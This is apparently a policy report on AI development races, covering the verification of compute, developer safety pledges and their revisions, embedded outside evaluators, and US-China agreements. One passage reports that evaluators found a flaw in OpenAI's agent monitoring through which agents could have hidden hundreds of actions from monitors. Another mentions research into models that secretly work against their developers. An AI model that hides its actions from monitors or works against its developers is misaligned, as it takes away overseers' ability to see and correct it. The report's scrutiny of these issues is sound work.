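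The formula also shows why tests become less useful as models improve. Near the top of the scale, a rise from 98 to 99 percent represents about 18 times as much progress as a rise from 50 to 51 percent, but a few faulty questions can hide it. About 6.5 percent of the questions in MMLU, a once-popular test of general knowledge, contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93 percent without cheating, as the newsletter Understanding AI points out. When models reach the top of every available test, evaluators can show what the models can do but not what is beyond them. This matters to a worried rival, because a low upper limit on a model's abilities is more reassuring than a list of things it can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests that unsolved research problems might help establish such a limit.

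Outsiders also usually test only released models, which may not be a developer's most capable. Kaplan's published data included three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. According to 凤凰网, the November model scored well above the company's best public one. Including unreleased models can also change the apparent rate of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could support a one-time jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding internal models made a lasting acceleration much clearer and raised the estimate of its size from about 1.7 to 1.9 times.

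Those estimates concern the last criterion, AI that builds its own successors. METR, a non-profit evaluator, examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration but could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed sensitive passages from the public version, partly because explaining the acceleration might help others to go faster. That precaution is reasonable, but it means a rival can read the alarming conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it.

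Anthropic also publishes its own measure, estimating that since August its Claude models have led 26 percent of its AI research and development and taken some part in more than 90 percent, as Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports. If AI did a share *f* of the work in no time and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go 1/(1 − *f*) times as fast. A share of 26 percent would make it 1.35 times as fast, 90 percent 10 times, and 99 percent 100 times. A steady rise in the percentage could therefore correspond to a much steeper rise in speed.

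### What outsiders can check now

Satellites, chip sales and electricity use can reveal that a large data centre exists, but they reveal much less about what happens inside. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* asks how anyone could confirm that Anthropic had postponed a training run from November to January, when outsiders saw neither the original date nor the work. The author believes that something was delayed, because Anthropic's share prospectus reported a delay and the company could face legal trouble for a false statement. This kind of evidence would not be available for a secret government laboratory, which would not publish a prospectus.

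Researchers are building tools to check narrower claims without exposing the model itself. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three examples:

- a group of chips is only running models, not training them
- the model on those chips is one that has passed certain tests
- a training run is following the agreed code and data

Inspectors can check such claims by repeating some of the work. Network taps record the data passing between machines, and the inspectors rerun a sample on equipment they trust. Chips can round numbers differently, so the inspectors look for differences too large to come from rounding. Other tools measure power use or confirm that a machine's memory holds nothing hidden.

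Amodo, an engineering firm that builds this equipment, is testing the method on one rack of Nvidia's H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. These trials are useful but far smaller than a frontier data centre. Inspectors also cannot sample the work of an undeclared cluster.

The first of the three claims, "No training here", also has a loophole. A cluster that automates AI research can spend most of its time running models, because its artificial researchers are models. They could write code and produce training data there, then send both to a smaller site for training. The claim could therefore be true of even the most worrying cluster in the country. To assess such a cluster, inspectors would need to know which model was running and whether it was answering customers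 or doing research.

### How officials might read the evidence

RAND has used exercises to explore how officials might respond to a rival's progress. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the same scenario. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and participants weighed options from their staffs and recommended a course of action to the American president.

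The participants first received intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a project to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support. Participants had to judge two technical claims, each from a source with its own reasons for making it.

Participants' responses depended largely on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who did favoured aggressive responses that would bypass the government's normal procedures, and were more willing to accept steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who cared more about safety considered giving up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. Participants' estimates of how long the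 government had to act depended on how they defined AGI.

Six discussions of one scenario can't show how often real officials would choose each course. Participants also played American roles, and Chinese leaders might interpret an American project differently. But the discussions suggest that two officials could agree on every observable fact in the table of criteria and still disagree about what to do, because the expected shift in power is a forecast. Participants wanted the government to be able to quickly assess whether a lead would last. Developing that ability is probably a better use of money than another estimate of a rival's chips.

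### Three invented cases

Suppose a company in one country opens a data centre with 100,000 chips to run a public chatbot on models that have been on sale to anyone for a year. In a second country, a state-backed laboratory fills an existing building with 20,000 chips, where thousands of AI agents design new models and no human approves their decisions. A third country trains a model to find and fix flaws in the software of its power grid, banks and armed forces. None of these countries is in a crisis.

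| Criterion | Consumer data centre | Closed research cluster | Cyber-defence model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected shift in power | Small | Possibly very large | Moderate, but larger if rivals have nothing similar |
| Warning time | Long, unless the use changes | Short, and shrinking with each generation | Probably months |
| Threat to a rival's deterrent | None directly | Unknown | Serious if it can enter nuclear command networks |
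| Offensive or defensive effect | Little of either | Unknown | Both |
| Military or civilian purpose | Civilian, but the chips suit either | Impossible to tell from outside | Mixed |
| Visibility | High | Low | Low, apart from published fixes |
| Reversibility | High | Low, because the know-how remains | Mixed, because the government can keep flaws secret |
| AI building its successors | No | Yes | Not by design |

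The consumer data centre is neither provocative nor destabilising in its present use. The main concern is that its use could change, and a rival would want some warning of that. If each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40 percent efficiency, the site could carry out 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 29 days.

Hendrycks and colleagues would leave this site alone, and Mazarr would have no reason to attack it. Trump would presumably welcome it if it were American. Supporters of shared limits disagree about it. The site would satisfy the AI Futures Project's proposed rules, which would reserve most compute for customers, but the treaty drafted by Scher and Barnett would subject it to inspection because it has far more than 16 advanced chips.

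The closed cluster is destabilising even before anyone discovers it, because a rival may soon have much less time to respond than it thinks. Suppose the next three generations of AI take 6, 3 and 1.5 months to develop. A rival that needs nine months to confirm what is happening and agree on a response will by then face an AI two generations better than the one that first worried it. The project becomes provocative once the rival learns of it.

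The four views lead to very different actions here. Hendrycks and Khoja would consider sabotage clearly warranted. Mazarr would doubt the intelligence, see a serious risk of starting a war, and prefer to make his own country harder to hurt. Amodei would want outside evaluators and a waiting period before the new models could help build others. Scher and Barnett would ban the research and allow sabotage as a last resort against a country outside their treaty.

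Those who want to stay ahead would probably judge the cluster by who owns it. They would see a domestic cluster as a lead worth protecting and a foreign one as a reason to move faster and tighten chip controls, although 20,000 chips may be few enough to smuggle.

The cyber-defence model is the hardest to classify, because the search for flaws could serve either defence or attack. What the government does with the flaws is a better guide. If it reports them to software makers, users everywhere become safer, including the rival's banks and power stations, and the rival can see the fixes being released. If few appear, the rival may suspect that the government is saving flaws for an attack. Even a long list of fixes would not prove that the government had reported every flaw, and no government would publish the weaknesses of its own missile systems.

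Frelinger and Mueller would probably support the model as a way to make society more resilient, especially if the government shared the fixes. The model would pose a problem for supporters of MAIM, since better cyber defences would protect a future bid for dominance from the mildest forms of sabotage. Amodei's waiting period would allow defensive use, but his other rules might require tests and safeguards first. The draft treaty would forbid the training run if it exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Advocates of staying ahead would want their own country to have the model first. A rival would have most to fear from the model at that stage, because the flaws in the rival's own systems would still be open and it would have no similar tool to find them. If the government used the model against the rival's networks during a dispute, the defensive programme would become escalatory even though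 the model itself had not changed.

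## What developers have committed to, and whether it held

Outsiders can check very little of what happens inside a frontier laboratory, so a rival government has to rely partly on the developer's promises. A promise is good evidence of restraint only if keeping it would hurt the developer. A company gives up little by publishing a safety report, but it could lose customers, investors and staff by halting a training run while competitors carry on. Developers have made both kinds of promise since 2018, and they have been better at keeping those that require little sacrifice.

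### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

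None of the later promises goes as far as this one, under which OpenAI would have stopped competing altogether. But OpenAI alone would decide whether the other project was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and the term "AGI" was vague enough to leave much room for argument. The clause also required nothing of OpenAI while it was ahead, and the same charter committed the company to staying on the cutting edge.

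OpenAI later listed the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as a safeguard to keep its incentives in line with a good outcome. In April 2026 the company published new principles that leave the clause out, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. As far as the public knows, OpenAI never invoked the clause, and nothing tested it before the company dropped it.

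### Limits that companies set for themselves

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, 16 companies agreed not to "develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated", according to the UK government's summary. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025.

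The Seoul commitments make no exception for what rivals do, so they look stricter than most later commitments. But each company decides which risks it considers intolerable and publishes its own thresholds, as Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains. This weakens the commitments, because a company that reaches one of its thresholds can stop, improve its safeguards or rewrite the threshold, and rewriting is usually easiest. The signatories promised to be open about how they carried out the commitments, but they did not appoint anyone to check.

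OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to The Decoder, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Only the Critical threshold can therefore delay a model's development. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are good enough, and under the framework the company's leaders decide and a board committee oversees them.

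In April 2025 OpenAI added an exception. If another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI "may adjust our requirements". According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company would first have to do four things:

- confirm that the risks have really changed
- announce the adjustment publicly
- judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
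- keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than the rival's

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the exception as soon as it appeared. The duty to announce an adjustment is valuable because competitors and governments would learn of it, but the other conditions could permit a large drop in safety. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 percent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped half, OpenAI could let its own fall to 60 percent and still be more protective than the rival, although 40 times as many dangerous requests would get through. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI would judge whether it was met. It could argue that anyone refused by its model would use the rival's.

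### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. Anthropic said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the promise also covered releasing models.

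For two years the policy changed what Anthropic built. To meet the third level, ASL-3, the company developed filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and it activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. It also changed the rules. Anthropic's version history (2026) records that the company once finished a round of tests three days late, and then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. That May, it also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed these changes and considered them minor, but they show how easily a company can loosen its own rules.

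Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined. On 10 February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research, but admitted that it was becoming harder to be confident about this. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the promise to pause.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic will do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide measures "unilaterally". It does promise to delay development and release in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe was under control,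 or until it lost its lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic would then wait until it was at least as safe as they were.

This leaves out the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has four relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of showing it is careful. The chance that all four do so is 41 percent. A clear lead is also unlikely. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei himself says the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart.

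These conditions may already matter. Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. METR's November estimate was that the company's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. This suggests Anthropic is near or past that level, although the two measures use different baselines.

The new policy is better on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a report on its risks every three to six months, and must get an outside review if the report covers a highly capable model and withholds important information. It invited reviews before the policy required them. METR (2026) examined the part of the first report on automated research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with an updated review. In April, Anthropic also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose its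 board, to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

### The dispute over the change

Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe, because careless developers would set the pace and the company that paused would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

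Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons when it announced the change. First, it had hoped its thresholds would create agreement about when AI was dangerous, but test results often left it unsure whether a model had crossed one. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, one company might be unable to implement the highest safeguards alone, since RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was not yet achievable and would probably need government help.

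Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the revision inside Anthropic, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been free to change the policy. Earlier versions had warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

Many people did get that impression. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change openly and in advance, but argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on. He thinks this will make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another.

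The Center for AI Safety, which Dan Hendrycks directs, organised a harsher statement in November 2026. Its signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited the decision to drop the pledge. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree on what Anthropic should do.

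Anthropic is right that a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, and that stopping might hardly reduce the danger if they carried on. But Anthropic could have foreseen this in 2023, and Karnofsky's defence implies that it did. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could pause until it can, and Anthropic had followed similar logic when it applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution.

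It is harder to judge whether Anthropic does more good by influencing its competitors than harm by speeding them up. The evidence for its influence is fairly good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's, and California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. But that influence has not led any major competitor to promise unconditionally to stop. Whatever Anthropic's motives, foreign governments have seen that a developer can withdraw its strongest promise just as keeping it is about to require sacrifices.

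### Restraint without a pledge

Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic postponed its next main training run anyway, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). No accident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not going well enough by January. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and Freedom Bunker report that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

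Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", but Lifland estimated that it would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The commercial cost could still be considerable, given that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

Anthropic is also trying out its 14-day version of Amodei's waiting period. If a new model doubles the speed of research, the wait delays research by about seven days per generation.

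These steps show that a company can hold back without a prior commitment, and they are better evidence than an untested pledge. But they give a rival less to rely on than a pledge would, because Anthropic chose them itself and could reverse them at any time. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but he named no test for deciding that.

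Pausing releases does even less to reassure a foreign government. When Amodei first called for a slowdown, Elon Musk of xAI replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would protect people from misuse, but a rival state might think the build-up was continuing in secret.

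Anthropic has done better on its goals for its own safety work than on its pledge to stop. It aimed to build an internal system by January 2027 that would find weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. It finished in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the roadmap now includes a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027. Anthropic calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments, so missing one would not break a promise.

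### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to four layers of checks, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length:

- Each company uses "robust internal controls" to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
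- An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

The signatories also agreed to meet to develop common standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law as the technology develops.

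The accord doesn't limit compute, training or the speed of research, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also doesn't call for Nvidia to sell fewer chips. It creates no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so a company could choose an undemanding auditor. The auditors report to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the results.

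No one can enforce the accord either. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

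That is a fair description of the accord as a restraint on a build-up. It may still be useful as a standard for auditing, because the main American competitors accepted the same duties at the same time and none is put at a disadvantage by carrying them out. A later agreement to limit the pace of development would need auditors who were already familiar with the companies.

### Evaluators inside the companies

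From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. Staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers worked on devices that could not leave the building. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

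In three weeks of access, the evaluators found serious problems that OpenAI had missed. The public learned much less than OpenAI did, because OpenAI received a 61-page report while the evaluators published only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal what it had removed.

In September, Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may discuss most things with them as they would with a colleague.

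METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without approval. Anthropic can insist on removing customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it designs its models. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, but may not reveal what was removed. Evaluators with less access have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that does narrow reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

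OpenAI announced agreements with four groups on 16 November. Apollo Research is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is examining alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is analysing what happens inside models during training (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

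OpenAI's terms are tighter than Anthropic's. Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish anything it learned by talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

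If an Anthropic engineer mentioned over lunch that the company had skipped a safety test, METR could publish that without asking for confirmation. If Apollo heard the same from an OpenAI engineer, it would have to find other evidence or ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal, and the embarrassment might make OpenAI cooperate.

Such a conversation would also be less likely at OpenAI. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet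 exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

Anthropic therefore kept its September promise within five weeks, while OpenAI has so far kept only part of Altman's. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of the pledge but plausibly satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cited when it announced them.

Neither company has given evaluators the power to stop a training run or a release. Evaluators can still make concealment harder and give regulators or competitors a reason to act.

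### Which promises limit a build-up

| Promise | What it limits | Trigger | Allowance for rivals' conduct | Who checks | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | Competing with a leading project | The project nears AGI | Applies only if the rival is careful | OpenAI | Missing from its 2026 principles |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Development and release | Risk passes the company's own threshold | None | Each company | Companies can move their thresholds |
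| OpenAI's framework, 2025 version | Release, and development at the Critical level | Dangerous capability without enough safeguards | OpenAI may loosen its rules if a rival releases a risky system | OpenAI's leaders and board | Still in force in 2026 |
| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Training and release | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Anthropic kept the right to revise | Anthropic | Dropped in February 2026 |
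| Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Development and release of highly capable models | A clear lead, or rivals that are all careful | No duty to delay in a close race with a careless rival | Anthropic, with some outside review | In force |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, 2026 | Use of a new model in AI research | Any model that advances the frontier | None | Anthropic | In use as an experiment |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing, but requires controls and audits | None | None | Auditors whom each company chooses | Voluntary |
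| Anthropic's evaluators, 2026 | Nothing, but allows outside scrutiny | None | None | METR | Kept |
| OpenAI's evaluators, 2026 | Nothing, but allows outside scrutiny | None | None | Four outside groups | Partly kept |

None of these nine promises limits the size of a build-up, whether in chips, data centres or the number of AI systems a company runs. Six could slow or stop development, but OpenAI has left its charter clause out of its current principles and Anthropic has dropped its 2023 commitment to pause. Only Anthropic's 14-day wait applies to every model that advances the frontier. The Seoul commitments, OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's current policy take effect only when a company decides that its own conditions for holding back have been met.

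## What governments have committed to

By early December 2026, no state had promised another that it would build less frontier AI. A rival has more reason to trust a state's promise than a company's, because a company's board can rewrite most of its promises, while governments can bind companies by law and one another by treaty.

States could make four kinds of promise about AI. They could limit what they build, limit how they use it, tell each other about dangerous incidents, or agree not to attack each other's AI projects.

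| Kind of promise | Agreement | Who made it | Form | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on building | None | – | – | Empty |
| Limits on use | Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | The US and dozens of other states, but not China or Russia | Non-binding text | No inspections |
| Limits on use | Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | The US and China | A matching sentence in each government's summary | Not renewed at the November summit |
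| Limits on use | Human involvement in military decisions, 2026 | The US and China | Spoken, and described by the American side | Undefined |
| Notice of incidents | AI incident channel, 2026 | The US and China | Both governments' summaries | Agreed, with no published rules |
| No attacks on AI projects | None | – | – | Empty |

Neither American export controls nor the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI commits a government to limit its own AI build-up. The export controls restrict China's AI, not America's, and China never agreed to them. The convention is a binding treaty, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no ceiling on compute or capability and excludes national defence.

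### Promises about military use

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. States that endorse it agree to test their military AI, train the people who use it and have senior officials oversee the uses with the most serious consequences. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they did not intend. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration.

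The declaration is a reasonable list of good practice, but nobody checks whether states follow it. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other states signed up. American interest in such declarations has since faded. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign principles that 35 countries accepted.

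Presidents Biden and Xi made a new version of the nuclear pledge when they met in Lima in November 2024. Both governments reported that the leaders had affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress wrote a similar principle into American policy the next month. The pledge is narrow, and it was easy to make because neither country was known to want a machine to decide. It still matters, because a state that feared a disarming first strike might be tempted to automate its retaliation.

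Neither government has given the other a way to check that it is keeping the pledge. The pledge also leaves open how much AI may do before a human decides, for example whether it may interpret radar data or recommend a response.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments' accounts of their September summit nearly match. In a fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with another round by November. It also announced a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same points. The main difference is that the American text calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred name for it.

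Neither account defines an incident, sets a deadline for reporting one or names the office that would receive the report. China's foreign ministry added that the two armed forces would sign a memorandum on crisis communications, according to CBS News, but the ministry's one-page statement gave few details.

Economic officials have led the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue took place during trade consultations in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had met to set it up, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. These officials meet often, which helps keep the dialogue going. But they don't command armed forces, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt their work on AI.

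On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also described the channel as a direct way for them to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging test methods could help the two governments negotiate a limit, because they would first need some agreement on what counts as dangerous.

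Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The article doesn't mention military decisions or the incident channel.

The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had reached a more specific agreement. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

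If the pledge covers any military decision, a drone may not choose its own target, but if it covers only major operations, a commander could approve an offensive and leave every later choice to machines. An intelligence agency that used AI to sabotage a data centre might not break either version of the pledge, because it could deny that the sabotage was a military operation.

An oral understanding can still influence how officials behave, and leaders may speak more freely when they don't have to negotiate a text. But Beijing has not published these terms, so it could later say Xi agreed only to the general principle.

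Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has explained what these would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The guardrails could eventually limit building, although both governments have rejected a slowdown. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that a new American rule restricting China's access to AI chips took effect the day the leaders met.

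The two presidents also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. It doesn't mention AI, though it would have been an obvious place to renew the 2024 pledge and include Russia.

Their next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, which Trump says Xi will attend (aif.ru, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Stan (*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026) reported in September that the United States planned to press G20 members not to create any AI oversight bodies, so a new institution looks unlikely.

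### Why nobody has promised not to attack

No government has adopted Mazarr's proposed pledge to leave a rival's AI programme alone. General rules offer some protection. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. UN members have also endorsed a voluntary norm against cyberattacks that damage other countries' critical infrastructure. But a state planning sabotage could argue that a secret AI laboratory is not critical infrastructure, or deny involvement.

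A more specific precedent is the 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these sites every January. The agreement does not limit what either country builds.

An AI version could list large data centres. Satellites can already find most of these, so the lists would reveal little. But a state would be very unlikely to list a secret laboratory, the kind of site its rival would most want to sabotage. It would also be hard to show that a party had broken the promise through a covert cyberattack.

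A deeper reason for the gap is that a government afraid of a rival's superintelligence may see sabotage as its last means of stopping the project. It is unlikely to give this up unless the rival accepts limits on what it builds, and the rival may refuse those limits while it fears attack. Negotiators might therefore have to settle the two missing commitments, on sabotage and on development limits, together. An agreement could protect declared sites as long as they stayed open to inspection and within an agreed limit.

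### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the group to adopt a Manchester Compact on AI at its summit on 27–28 November that year, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He announced the plan on 30 November 2026, citing a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. It had found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

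10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know about them.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

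Most of these duties would fall on companies. States would have to make their developers report incidents and admit independent experts, probably by passing new laws. The proposal would not require states to cap their compute, keep AI out of military operations or refrain from attacking one another's projects.

It could still become a limit on building. Burnham wants human control "at every level" of AI development, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Taken literally, this would rule out recursive self-improvement without people in charge. A weaker reading would let a company use AI for nearly all the research as long as an employee approved the final model. The drafters will have to choose between these readings, and the weaker one will be much easier for Washington and Beijing to accept.

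The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that Burnham plans to outline his ideas there. But enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, citing Politico, says he is expected to avoid any major step in Miami and begin private talks. Few people know what form the compact will take. Trump has said that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, so Britain may have to start with a coalition of willing states.

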